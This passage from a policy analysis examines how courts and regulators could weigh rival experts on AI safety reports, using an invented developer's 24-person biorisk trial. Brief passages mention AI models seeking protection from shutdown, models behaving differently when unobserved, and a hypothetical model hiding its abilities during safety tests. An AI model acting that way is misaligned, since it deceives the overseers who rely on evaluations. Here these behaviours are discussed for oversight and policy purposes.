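A regulator who cited all three would have fewer than three independent opinions. Bengio chairs the first project, co-chairs the UN panel, was an author of the Singapore document and sits on the EU's Scientific Panel. Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir are UN panel members who were senior advisers to the International AI Safety Report, which the UN panel cites as a source. The overlap is understandable in a small field, and nothing suggests that anyone simply followed Bengio. But because the bodies share people and evidence, a mistake made by one could also appear in the others' work.

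### Which experts?

No single specialist can judge a whole safety report, because its parts call for different expertise. In Larkfield's case, a regulator might divide the work like this.

| Question about Larkfield's report | Who could answer it | What they might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Can a trial with 24 people show that the model gives no help? | Statisticians and people who design trials | Whether the task resembles weapons work |
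| Would a good written plan lead to success in a laboratory? | Biologists with practical experience | How quickly models are improving |
| Did the testers bring out the model's full ability? | Machine-learning researchers and model evaluators | Which abilities matter most to an attacker |
| Could someone steal the model or get around its safeguards? | Cybersecurity specialists | What the stolen model would let a novice do |
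| Does the whole argument justify release? | Safety engineers | Ways in which AI models fail unlike machines |

Machine-learning researchers are an obvious group to poll because there are many of them and they know how the models work, but they don't necessarily know much about safety research. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", one of the basic arguments for worrying about loss of control. It holds that AI systems with very different goals might all seek things like resources or protection from being shut down.

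AI safety researchers know the arguments about catastrophic risk, but many chose the field because those arguments convinced them, so a poll of them will probably overrepresent concern about catastrophe. A poll of all machine-learning researchers will include many people who have never considered the subject carefully. I know of no neutral way to combine the two groups, and the literature on consensus doesn't contain one.

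Specialists in the harm itself can judge how a more capable AI model would affect the risk, but they may be poor judges of when such a model will arrive. In a 2025 study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Most of the experts didn't expect models to reach that level before 2030, but follow-up testing suggested that an OpenAI model released in April 2025 already had.

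Safety engineers would probably fail more reports than AI researchers would. Ziosi and colleagues observe that AI companies' new safety practices often fit badly with established risk management and may undermine it. An engineer from the nuclear industry may expect an argument that starts with the design, as Feakins and colleagues do, while an AI researcher expects good test results. Each group could reach its own consensus, with opposite verdicts on the same report.

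Ziosi and colleagues also separate problems on which researchers lack consensus from those on which researchers apparently agree but companies haven't acted. A regulator could be strict about the second kind immediately, since no further research is needed to show that the company fell short.

A regulator who wants to cite "the experts" should therefore name the claim first and then the community that studies it. Courts face a similar choice when they ask whether a method is generally accepted in its field. A company's lawyers will prefer the field whose experts would judge its report more favorably.

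### Who pays the experts?

Nobody keeps a register of people qualified to judge a frontier safety report, so the share who work for developers is hard to measure. Even Khan, who criticizes the companies' influence, accepts that it is probably large. Other experts have recently left a developer, hope to join one, or are paid by one for testing.

Miller imagines that several kinds of study all find that passive smoking doesn't cause lung cancer, and that tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for every one. The industry's money would then be a better explanation for the agreement than the truth of the finding. He recommends looking for agreement among researchers with different financial ties, in both the private and public sectors. He doesn't suggest ignoring everyone in the industry.

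In AI, access to models can matter as much as money. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes how SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological abilities, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days, and SecureBio reduced the scope of its work to fit, but it ended up with four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

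An evaluator that criticizes a developer too strongly might get less time with its next model. METR, which doesn't take payment from AI companies, has disclosed that its access to unpublished models and free use of AI products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. Accenture, the consulting firm whose evaluators will have employee-like access at Anthropic, has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its AI tools. Neither Accenture's nor Anthropic's press release addressed the possible conflict, according to NPR.

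Limited access also constrains experts who have no conflict of interest. If ten honest scientists with no financial ties to OpenAI rely on the same four days of testing, their conclusions share any gaps in that testing. Their agreement would therefore fail Miller's second condition.

The UN panel has faced both kinds of objection. Its members serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government or other source. But SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* notes that one member is a head of research and engineering at Google DeepMind and another is a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory. Tucker and colleagues point out that the panel's report names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of members' interests. A United Nations (2025)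 draft of the panel's terms of reference would have required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but the public wouldn't necessarily see what they disclosed to the UN.

Other scientific bodies differ in how they handle experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a committee review disclosures in confidence. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish itemised declarations and set rules for when members must step aside. They say the missing information isn't evidence that anyone has captured the panel. One of them, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

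Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel warns about developers assessing their own products, yet relies heavily on figures from developers and organisations close to them, such as estimates of how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is growing. The criticism is fair because the panel doesn't explain how it corrects for this problem. It is harder to say what the panel should have used instead, since so few people outside the industry can run such tests.

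In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts". These ties don't show that the panel's findings are wrong, and its brief on OpenAI's models was unflattering to the company. But a developer that wants to dismiss the panel, or a critic who thinks it too lenient, can now point to its funding instead of addressing its evidence.

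The Inquirer reported that the United States objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the panel and refused to cede authority over AI to international bodies. So a regulator in Washington would probably gain little by citing the panel, even if its science is good. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reports that Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia.

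Insiders know things that no outsider could learn from published documents, such as which tests failed and how the company trained the model. Anthropic's staff, for example, told METR that one of their own experiments had methodological problems, which changed METR's view of the risk. Insiders can also be blunt. NPR quotes an OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching. Excluding anyone with ties to a developer would be the simplest rule, but it would lose this knowledge and candor. The EU comes close to that rule by barring members of its Scientific Panel from working for AI providers during their term.

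Selsam's warning is more convincing because it goes against his employer's interest. If a Larkfield scientist said the 24-person trial was adequate, a regulator would want to hear the same from someone Larkfield doesn't pay. A regulator could therefore question insiders as witnesses, give outside specialists the same records, and leave the verdict to the outsiders. If both groups agreed that the trial proved nothing, Larkfield would have difficulty dismissing their conclusion as ignorant or biased.

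## How would a court choose between rival experts?

A court can find a safety report misleading without waiting for scientists to agree. The judge first decides which experts are reliable enough to testify, and a jury (or the same judge) then decides whom to believe. Scientific consensus matters mostly at the first step, and mainly when an expert relies on a new technique.

No court is known to have ruled on whether a frontier safety report was adequate. Lawyers in the first such case would have to argue from older judgments about subjects such as roadside eye tests, tugboats, nuclear waste and antibiotics in animal feed.

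### Who makes the first finding

Suppose California's Attorney General sues Larkfield, the invented developer, over its claim that its model gives novices "no significant help". The court would be the first official body to judge the 24-person trial. The Attorney General would normally have to show that the claim was more likely than not false or misleading, so if both sides' experts are equally convincing, Larkfield wins. For safety cases, by contrast, Buhl and colleagues recommend that the developer should have to convince a sceptical reader.

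In the EU, the European Commission could fine Larkfield over the same trial, and Larkfield could then ask the EU's courts to annul the decision. The judges would review the Commission's work, so a judge who found Larkfield's statistician slightly more convincing might still uphold the fine. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice would carry weight, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that neither binds the courts.

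A lawsuit also gives the Attorney General powers that SB 53 doesn't, because each side in a civil case can normally demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Her statistician could then read Larkfield's test logs and discover that the participants had used the wrong version of the model.

### Which experts a court will hear

Federal courts follow the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023). The side that calls an expert must show that four things are more likely true than not: her knowledge will help the court, she has enough facts or data, her methods are reliable, and she has applied them reliably to the case.

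In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that judges might assess an expert's method by asking whether anyone can test it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, what standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. No single answer is decisive, so a federal court can hear an expert whose method only a recognised minority of scientists use.

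An older test, from *Frye v. United States* (1923), requires general acceptance. In that case, a federal appeals court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector. New York and Illinois still apply the test to new scientific methods.

California courts apply two tests to expert evidence. The California Supreme Court adopted the first, general acceptance for new techniques, in *People v. Kelly* (1976), a case about identifying people from charts of their voices. It set out the second, which applies to all expert opinion, in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A judge must exclude an opinion if the expert relied on the wrong kind of material, if the material doesn't support her reasoning, or if she is speculating. In *Sargon*, a dental implant company with about $1.8 million in annual revenue claimed the profits it might have made as a world leader. Its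 expert compared it with the six largest companies in the business, and the court agreed with the trial judge that the comparison was too speculative for a jury to hear.

| Court | Test | Evidence it covers | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Rule 702 and *Daubert* | All expert testimony | No fixed amount; general acceptance is one consideration |
| California | *Sargon* | Expert opinion in general | None, but the material must support the opinion |
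| California | *Kelly* | New scientific techniques | A clear majority of the relevant scientists |
| New York | *Frye* | New scientific methods | General acceptance as reliable, without unanimity |
| Illinois | *Frye*, written into the state's own Rule 702 | New scientific methods | General acceptance, which can be less than a majority |

State courts would normally hear an attorney general's case under a state AI act, so the last four rows matter most for enforcement. Someone injured in another state might be able to sue Larkfield in federal court, where Rule 702 would apply.

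"General acceptance" means different things in different states. In *Donaldson v. Central Illinois Public Service* (2002), the Illinois Supreme Court said a method can qualify without the support of most experts, as long as specialists reasonably rely on it and it isn't experimental or of dubious validity. An Illinois court might therefore admit a technique that 40% of specialists support, while a California court would probably exclude it.

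Judges also consider whether the people who accept a method have a stake in it. In *Kelly*, the prosecution's only witness on general acceptance was a police officer who had built much of his career on voice charts, and the court doubted that he could report his opponents' views fairly. New York's highest court raised a similar concern in *People v. Williams* (2020). The New York City medical examiner's office had written its own software for analysing DNA and was the only body that used it. The court ruled that the trial judge should have held a hearing on whether the field accepted the software, and it wanted support from people with no professional interest in the software's success. Larkfield would face the same objection if it relied on a private test that only its own staff had used.

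Even wide agreement among experts might not be enough under federal law. The committee notes in the U.S. Code quote a Supreme Court remark that general acceptance does not show reliability when the discipline itself is unreliable, as with astrology. A lawyer could use that remark to challenge a safety test that every AI company runs but nobody has checked against real behaviour.

### When is a method new?

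In *People v. Leahy* (1994), the California Supreme Court considered a sobriety test in which an officer watches for jerking movements of the eyes. Police had used the test for about 30 years, but the court treated it as new because study and confirmation by scientists counted for more than long use by the police, and because lawyers in several states were still challenging it.

The same reasoning would apply to a test that AI companies have used in every system card for years without independent confirmation. Illinois judges might be less strict, because *Donaldson* describes a new method as one that is "original or striking" or doesn't resemble anything people already use.

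In *Leahy*, California's Attorney General asked the court to drop or loosen the general-acceptance test, complaining that it depended on "nose counting" among scientists. The same office now enforces SB 53, and the test could exclude its own experts.

A technique can become accepted while cases are still going on. In 1992 a California appeals court rejected a common way of calculating DNA match probabilities because geneticists disagreed about whether it worked for people with shared ancestry. The California Supreme Court accepted the calculation in *People v. Soto* (1999), largely because a new National Research Council report had generally recommended it in 1996. A similarly specific report on novice biology trials could have the same effect, but the international assessments of AI risk published so far are too general.

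Even when a technique is accepted, experts must apply it correctly. In *People v. Venegas*, the California Supreme Court accepted the FBI's method of DNA testing but held that the conviction had to be reversed because the FBI hadn't followed the recommended procedure for calculating the odds of a chance match.

### The experts in Larkfield's case

The Attorney General's best witness would be a statistician who testified that 24 people were too few to support the claim of "no significant help". She would rely mainly on confidence intervals, which statisticians have used for decades, so *Kelly* and *Frye* shouldn't bar her testimony. It would also satisfy *Sargon* and Rule 702, because her conclusion follows directly from Larkfield's published numbers.

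If she added that the model probably does help novices build weapons, she would go beyond her evidence, and Larkfield could ask the judge to exclude that opinion. Her evidence shows that the trial couldn't measure the danger, and she has no evidence of how large the danger is. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the US Supreme Court said that a judge may reject an opinion when there is too great an "analytical gap" between it and the data, and *Sargon* adopted the same phrase.

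The same rule restricts Larkfield. An expert for Larkfield who testified that the trial proves the model harmless would be claiming more than 24 results can support. The federal rule was amended in 2023 to emphasize that judges should stop experts from doing this. A more careful expert would say that the trial, the benchmark and the red-teamers' reports together make a large effect unlikely. A judge would probably allow that testimony, even if most of the expert's colleagues found the argument weak.

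Two biologists might then disagree about whether a good written plan predicts success in a laboratory. The court could hear both. Under the notes to Rule 702, finding one expert reliable doesn't make the opposing expert unreliable, and under *Sargon*, California judges may not choose between competing opinions or resolve scientific controversies when they decide what to admit. Each biologist would have to explain how their experience led to their opinion. According to the notes, judges should be more willing to exclude an expert whose inquiry is subjective and controversial.

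The general-acceptance test would matter much more for a machine-learning researcher's evidence. Suppose she has trained a classifier on the model's internal activity and says the results show that the model recognised Larkfield's safety tests and hid its abilities. The method is new, and researchers don't agree on how to measure this kind of awareness. California would probably exclude her evidence, and New York might too. A federal judge could admit it if the researcher had tested the classifier and knew its error rate, though she would need to connect what the model recognised with how it then behaved.

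Excluding immature methods therefore tends to help the side without the burden of proof. The Attorney General could lose her evidence of hidden abilities, and Larkfield could then point out that she hadn't proved any. *Kelly* wouldn't keep Larkfield's report out of court, even if its methods were doubtful, because the report contains the statement that the Attorney General says is misleading.

The experts also have to address the legal question in the case. In a lawsuit that went to trial in 2026, Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying a promise to keep the company a nonprofit. The judge warned lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by AI's dangers, ABC News reported. Musk's only expert on AI technology was Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, and the judge barred him from discussing extinction or catastrophe scenarios, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony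 on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026).

Russell did testify about other risks, including cybersecurity and misalignment. But eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* noted that his testimony didn't show that OpenAI had broken a specific founding commitment. Similarly, a famous scientist's testimony that advanced AI is dangerous would do little to show that one sentence in Larkfield's report was misleading.

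Once the judge has admitted both sides' experts, the court applies no further test of consensus. The jury or judge considers how well each expert explained the evidence and stood up to questioning. They can side with a lone dissenter, although opposing lawyers will point out that most of the field disagrees. Admitting a doubtful expert does less harm when a judge decides the facts without a jury, because the judge can hear the testimony and give it no weight.

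### An injured person's claim

Someone injured in an attack that Larkfield's model made possible could sue for negligence without relying on SB 53. She would need to prove that Larkfield owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused her injury. Courts haven't settled whether a frontier developer owes that duty to strangers harmed by a criminal using its model.

If she got past that question, Larkfield might call witnesses from other AI companies to testify that trials with 20 or 30 people are normal. A court would treat this custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof.

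The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio to hear the weather forecast. The court held the tugs' owners liable, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand wrote that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

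*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) uses the tugboat case to argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force. If courts ask what is reasonable and not just what is common, a plaintiff can point to guidance such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework. The argument is sound, but such a standard would only be evidence of what is reasonable. No court is known to have used one to find a frontier developer negligent over a safety report.

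The plaintiff's expert could also cite the 153-person trial by Hong and colleagues as proof that a much larger trial was possible, just as the few tugs with radios had shown what was possible in 1928. Larkfield could answer that even that trial was inconclusive.

Hand later expressed the comparison as a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose a larger trial would cost Larkfield $3 million and an attack would cause $10 billion in damage (both figures are invented). The trial would be worth it if it reduced the chance of an attack by more than 3 in 10,000. Experts could agree fairly easily on the cost of the trial, but would find it very hard to agree on whether it would reduce the risk by that much.

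Causation would probably be harder to prove than carelessness. Because the small trial didn't itself injure anyone, the plaintiff would have to show that a better trial would have revealed the danger, that Larkfield would then have added safeguards or held the model back, and that the attacker couldn't have carried out the attack using another model or the internet. Experts who agree that 24 participants were too few could still disagree about each of these points. An attorney general who sues over a misleading statement doesn't have to prove any of them.

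### When an American agency has decided

No US federal agency currently approves or rejects safety reports. If Congress created one, its scientific findings would be hard to overturn in court.

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), environmentalists challenged the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's licensing assumption that buried nuclear waste would release no radiation. The Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, and the Supreme Court upheld the assumption. It wrote that a court should generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science within its own field.

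The Supreme Court went further for environmental reviews in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after preparing a 3,600-page study. An appeals court faulted the board for not studying the effects of the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The Supreme Court reversed, saying that judges should accept an agency's choices about a study's scope and detail if they fall within a broad zone of reasonableness. A flaw in the study doesn't require a court to cancel the project unless the agency might have decided differently without it.

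*Seven County* concerned a law that requires agencies to study environmental effects but doesn't dictate what they decide. A court might review an AI regulator more closely if the regulator's statute banned unsafe models outright.

Deference protects whichever conclusion the agency reaches. If a federal AI regulator rejected Larkfield's report because of the 24-person trial, Larkfield would probably lose a court challenge. If the regulator accepted the report, a safety group that challenged the decision would probably lose too, as the environmentalists did in *Baltimore Gas*.

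But the agency must explain its decision. Less than three weeks after *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court decided *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars because it had come to doubt that the automatic belts would save many lives. It hadn't considered requiring airbags alone. The Court found the repeal arbitrary, since an agency must examine the relevant data and connect it rationally to its decision.

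If Larkfield had sent the regulator a second trial with 300 people and the regulator had rejected the report without mentioning that trial, a court could send the decision back to the regulator under *State Farm*. The regulator could then consider the second trial, explain why it was inadequate and reject the report again.

Judges decide what the statute means. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that courts may no longer accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law just because it is reasonable. If the law banned models that give "substantial assistance" to terrorists, a court would decide for itself whether those words cover a model that merely saves an expert some time. It would still defer to the regulator on how much time the model saves. Congress can also give an agency discretion over a term, in which case judges mainly check that the agency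 stays within the limits of that discretion.

A recent case involving Anthropic shows how much a dispute about AI can depend on how judges read a statute. The Defense Department removed the company from its supply chain after Anthropic refused to allow its models to carry out domestic mass surveillance or operate fully autonomous weapons. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision 2–1. It relied on a dictionary definition of "manipulating" that doesn't require bad intent, and held that openly restricting a product's uses could count. A critical account published by LawAI argues that Congress was worried about hidden sabotage and that the majority deferred heavily to the department on whether the risk was significant. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling is only indirect evidence of how the judges would treat a safety report, because they weren't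 reviewing one or choosing between scientists.

Some federal decisions are not subject to ordinary court review. The 2018 export control law exempts actions under it from the statute that *State Farm* applied, so it would have been difficult to argue that the Commerce Department acted arbitrarily when it blocked Fable 5, whatever the scientific evidence. A company could still raise other objections, for example that the department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

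New York courts would review a decision by the state's Department of Financial Services under state law. They can overturn an agency's action if it is arbitrary or rests on a legal error, but they usually defer to its technical judgements. The department's new AI office hasn't yet made any such judgements.

### When the European Commission has decided

EU courts also give regulators discretion on technical questions. They look for a "manifest error of assessment", meaning a mistake plain enough that the decision can't stand, so a reasonable disagreement between statisticians wouldn't be enough.

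The review is stricter than that phrase suggests. In *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said judges must check whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent, whether it includes everything relevant, and whether it can support the conclusion. A decision against Larkfield could fail this test if the Commission had relied on the published summary and ignored the test logs.

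The Commission must also examine the facts carefully and impartially. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), the university wanted to import a Japanese electron microscope duty-free, which it could do only if no European company made an equivalent. The Commission followed the advice of a group of experts and refused. The Court annulled the decision, partly because the experts didn't appear to have the necessary knowledge of chemistry, biology and geographical sciences and hadn't obtained it from anyone else.

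This case could matter for the Scientific Panel, whose working groups may have only three members. If three machine-learning researchers advised the Commission on Larkfield's laboratory trial without consulting a biologist, Larkfield would have a good argument that the Commission hadn't examined the matter properly.

The Commission doesn't have to follow its experts. The leading judgment is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), from 2002. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in feed to make animals grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Its own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. Pfizer, which made the drug, argued that the EU had ignored the science.

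Pfizer lost, and the court said that elected and accountable institutions, rather than scientists, decide how much risk the public should accept. They may act before the danger is certain, but not on a purely hypothetical risk. If they reject their experts' opinion, they must explain why, with reasoning of at least the same scientific standard. In this case, the EU institutions had drawn on parts of the committee's own analysis and on reports by other expert bodies.

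No court has applied *Pfizer* to the Scientific Panel. If one did, the Commission could restrict Larkfield's model even if the panel had found Larkfield's evidence acceptable, but it would need serious scientific reasons for disagreeing with the panel. The judgment would be less useful if the panel warned about the model and the Commission did nothing. Larkfield would have no reason to challenge the inaction, and outside critics rarely could, because they usually have to show that the decision affects them directly and individually.

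Uncertain science might also support one kind of decision and not another. Under *Pfizer*, the institutions can take precautions against a danger they can't yet prove. But when the Commission fines a company for breaking competition law, it has to prove the violation, and the company gets the benefit of any doubt. The courts would probably take the same approach to fines under the AI Act. The Commission could therefore justify restricting Larkfield's model because of an unresolved danger, but it couldn't fine Larkfield without proving that the trial fell short of the act's requirements. It wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous, so agreement among statisticians that the trial was too small would greatly help its case.

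Judges have more power over the size of a fine. Article 101 of the AI Act gives the Court of Justice "unlimited jurisdiction" to review fines, so the judges can substitute their own figure for the Commission's. They could halve Larkfield's fine on the grounds that specialists had only recently agreed on a suitable sample size. In competition cases, this power covers only the amount, and judges still apply the ordinary tests when deciding whether the company broke the law.

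### Asking a neutral panel

Judges can appoint their own experts instead of relying only on those the parties hire. Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows this in US federal courts, and sections 730 and 731 of California's Evidence Code cover similar appointments. Both sides can question the appointed expert and still call their own. EU judges can also commission expert reports. In the *Wood Pulp* cartel case, the Court of Justice had experts study the market, and in 1993 it annulled most of the European Commission's findings because the companies could have arrived at similar prices without colluding.

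The best-known American example is the science panel on silicone breast implants. By the mid-1990s, tens of thousands of women had claims against the manufacturers, and many said leaking silicone had caused diseases of the immune system and connective tissue. Juries had awarded some of them millions of dollars while the scientific evidence was still thin. Judge Sam Pointer in Alabama was handling the federal cases before trial.

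In May 1996 Pointer began appointing a national panel. A separate selection group looked for candidates without ties to the case, and lawyers for both sides could comment on them. Pointer chose four scientists, one each from epidemiology, immunology, toxicology and rheumatology. He asked them whether existing research gave a reliable basis for concluding that implants caused these diseases. He also asked whether scientists who disagreed with the panel would be disagreeing legitimately within their profession, so the court learned about the consensus as well as the evidence.

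The panel reported in late November 1998, two and a half years after the process began. It found no good evidence that the implants caused the diseases. The members also gave testimony that lawyers could use in later trials around the country, so each new court didn't have to start again. The federal judiciary paid about $800,000 for the work.

By then the largest manufacturer, Dow Corning, was bankrupt, and many of the other claims were already in settlement programmes, so the panel was only partly responsible for ending the litigation. But its report made the remaining disease claims much harder to win, and judges cited it when they excluded plaintiffs' experts. Claims about ruptures and other local injuries could continue, because the panel hadn't examined them.

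Even this carefully chosen panel faced a dispute over independence. The plaintiffs' lawyers learned that one member had financial dealings with a manufacturer while serving on the panel, but Pointer refused to disqualify him. A court looking for AI specialists would probably face more disputes of this kind.

Robert Jones, a judge in Oregon, worked faster. In 1996 he appointed four technical advisers to help him assess the experts in a group of implant cases. He held hearings that summer, and in December he ruled against the plaintiffs' evidence on disease in *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare*. Four advisers helping one judge can finish sooner than a panel reviewing a whole literature for courts across the country, but their advice is less likely to settle the question in other courts.

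In Larkfield's case, a judge could appoint a statistician, a laboratory biologist and a specialist in testing AI models, and order the company to show them its logs. These experts could probably tell the court within a few months whether 24 participants supported the published claim. They would find it much harder to say how dangerous the model is, because they might have only one small trial to go on, while Pointer's panel could draw on studies of thousands of women.

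If the panel took as long as Pointer's, Larkfield would probably have replaced the model several times by the time it reported. A penalty for a misleading statement could still be worth pursuing, because withdrawing the product doesn't make the statement true. The delay would matter much more if somebody wanted the court to stop a release. A court could make a panel's answer useful for longer by asking a general question, such as how large a novice trial has to be before a developer can claim "no significant help", because the answer would also apply to Larkfield's next model.

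## How have regulators of drugs, food, reactors and aircraft judged disputed safety files?

Regulators in older industries can often reject a safety file because it is unconvincing, without proving that the product is dangerous, but most of the AI laws don't grant this power.

These industries give experts different roles. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) consults outside specialists on new drugs but makes the decision itself. For many food ingredients, the legal test is whether experts agree that the ingredient is safe, but the company selling it can choose the experts. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected an application for a novel reactor in 2022 because the applicant hadn't answered their questions. In Britain, an independent adviser signed off the safety case for a military aircraft that later caught fire, killing its crew. Three years after the accident,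 a barrister found that the safety case was full of errors.

### Drugs: what experts could fairly conclude

Before a company can sell a new drug in the United States, the FDA requires it to run trials and uses the results to decide whether to approve the drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this combination of required testing and a regulator's decision on release "approval regulation". Companies follow the FDA's trial rules because they need its approval, and they test more than they otherwise would because the FDA is usually harder to convince than their own managers.

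In 1962, Congress set the standard for drug effectiveness in the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The Act requires "substantial evidence", meaning well-controlled studies from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims. Because the test is what experts could conclude, the company doesn't have to show that most of them have reached that conclusion. But expert opinion can't replace the studies. In *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), the US Supreme Court agreed with the FDA that doctors' impressions from treating patients were not enough.

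The act is just as strict about safety. It requires the FDA to refuse a drug if the company's tests fail to show that it is safe, even if they don't show that it is unsafe. Under a similar rule, a regulator could turn down Larkfield, the invented developer, simply because its 24-person trial proved so little.

For difficult decisions, the FDA often consults an advisory committee of outside specialists. They read the company's evidence and the agency's analysis, question both sides, usually in public, and vote on questions the FDA has written. The votes don't bind the agency. Since 2007, the FDA has had to explain why whenever it doesn't consult a committee before approving a drug with a new active ingredient. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) studied committee meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA disagreed with 22% of the recommendations. In about three-quarters of those cases,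 the agency was stricter than the committee.

In the best-known disagreement, the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 despite its advisory committee's doubts about the evidence. Biogen had run two trials with the same design, and only one had a favourable result. In November 2020 the FDA asked the committee whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

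The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021. It relied on a different argument, that the drug removed a protein from the brain and this was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three committee members resigned, and Biogen abandoned the drug in 2024. An agency that writes the questions can therefore bypass its experts without contradicting their answers. But outsiders could see how the experts had voted, which might not be possible with an opinion from the EU's Scientific Panel.

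Much of this system would be hard to copy for AI, because it depends on conditions that Carpenter and Ezell describe. The regulated product is a molecule, which stays the same after approval. Regulators know most of the ways a drug can hurt people, such as liver damage, and these injuries are usually common enough in trials to measure statistically. A frontier model can gain new tools after release, and nobody can run a trial that counts catastrophes.

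Some of the other conditions hold for frontier AI. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval may work best with a manageable number of companies, and only a handful train frontier models. Drug companies behave well partly because they will soon need approval for their next product, and AI developers release new models even more often.

A drug company can't easily hide a trial, because the FDA knows about it before the first patient takes the drug. An AI regulator could require the same advance notice with fairly little effort. Without it, Larkfield could run its novice trial four times and publish only the most reassuring result. If Larkfield had to register each trial in advance, a reviewer could ask what happened in the other three.

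### Food: consensus as the legal test

A company normally needs the FDA's approval before it puts a new additive in food. Since 1958, the law has exempted any substance that is generally recognized as safe (GRAS) among qualified experts. For a new ingredient, the experts' view must rest on scientific evidence of the same quantity and quality as the FDA requires for an approved additive. The key data normally have to be public, because experts in general must be able to see them. The experts don't have to be unanimous, but a serious split among them rules out the exemption.

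On paper this is a strict test. In practice, the company decides for itself whether its substance passes, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA. The process often works like this:

1. The company, or a consulting firm it hires, collects the studies.
2. One of them chooses a few scientists for a panel, and the company pays for their work.
3. The panel reviews the studies and signs a statement that qualified experts would generally consider the substance safe for its intended use.
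4. The company can start selling the substance. It may also notify the FDA, which replies either that it has no questions or that the notice doesn't provide a sufficient basis. A company that expects the second reply can ask the agency to stop its review.

*Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner, Alger and colleagues, 2013) examined who made these judgements in all 451 notices that companies voluntarily sent the FDA between 1997 and 2012.

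| Who made the safety judgement | Share of the 451 notices |
|---|---|
| An employee of the manufacturer | 22.4% |
| An employee of a consulting firm the manufacturer had chosen | 13.3% |
| A panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consulting firm | 64.3% |
| A standing panel chosen by a third party | None |

The 290 panels averaged 3.5 members, and the same people often served on them. One person sat on 128 panels (44%), and 225 panels (about 78%) included at least one of the ten experts who served most often.

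If the same person signs 128 statements of consensus, the statements mostly reflect that person's opinion, so it is hard to treat the panels as evidence of what experts in general thought. The study doesn't show that any of the substances was harmful, or that the busiest panellists gave bad advice. It also covered only the more visible part of the system, because it left out companies that never notified the FDA. Several of the researchers worked for the Pew Charitable Trusts, which was running a project on the regulation of food additives.

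The same legal test worked much better when the FDA applied it. In 2015 the agency decided that experts no longer generally recognised partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, as safe. It gave companies three years to remove them. The FDA had strong evidence linking the oils to heart disease, but legally it only had to show that there was no longer a consensus that they were safe.

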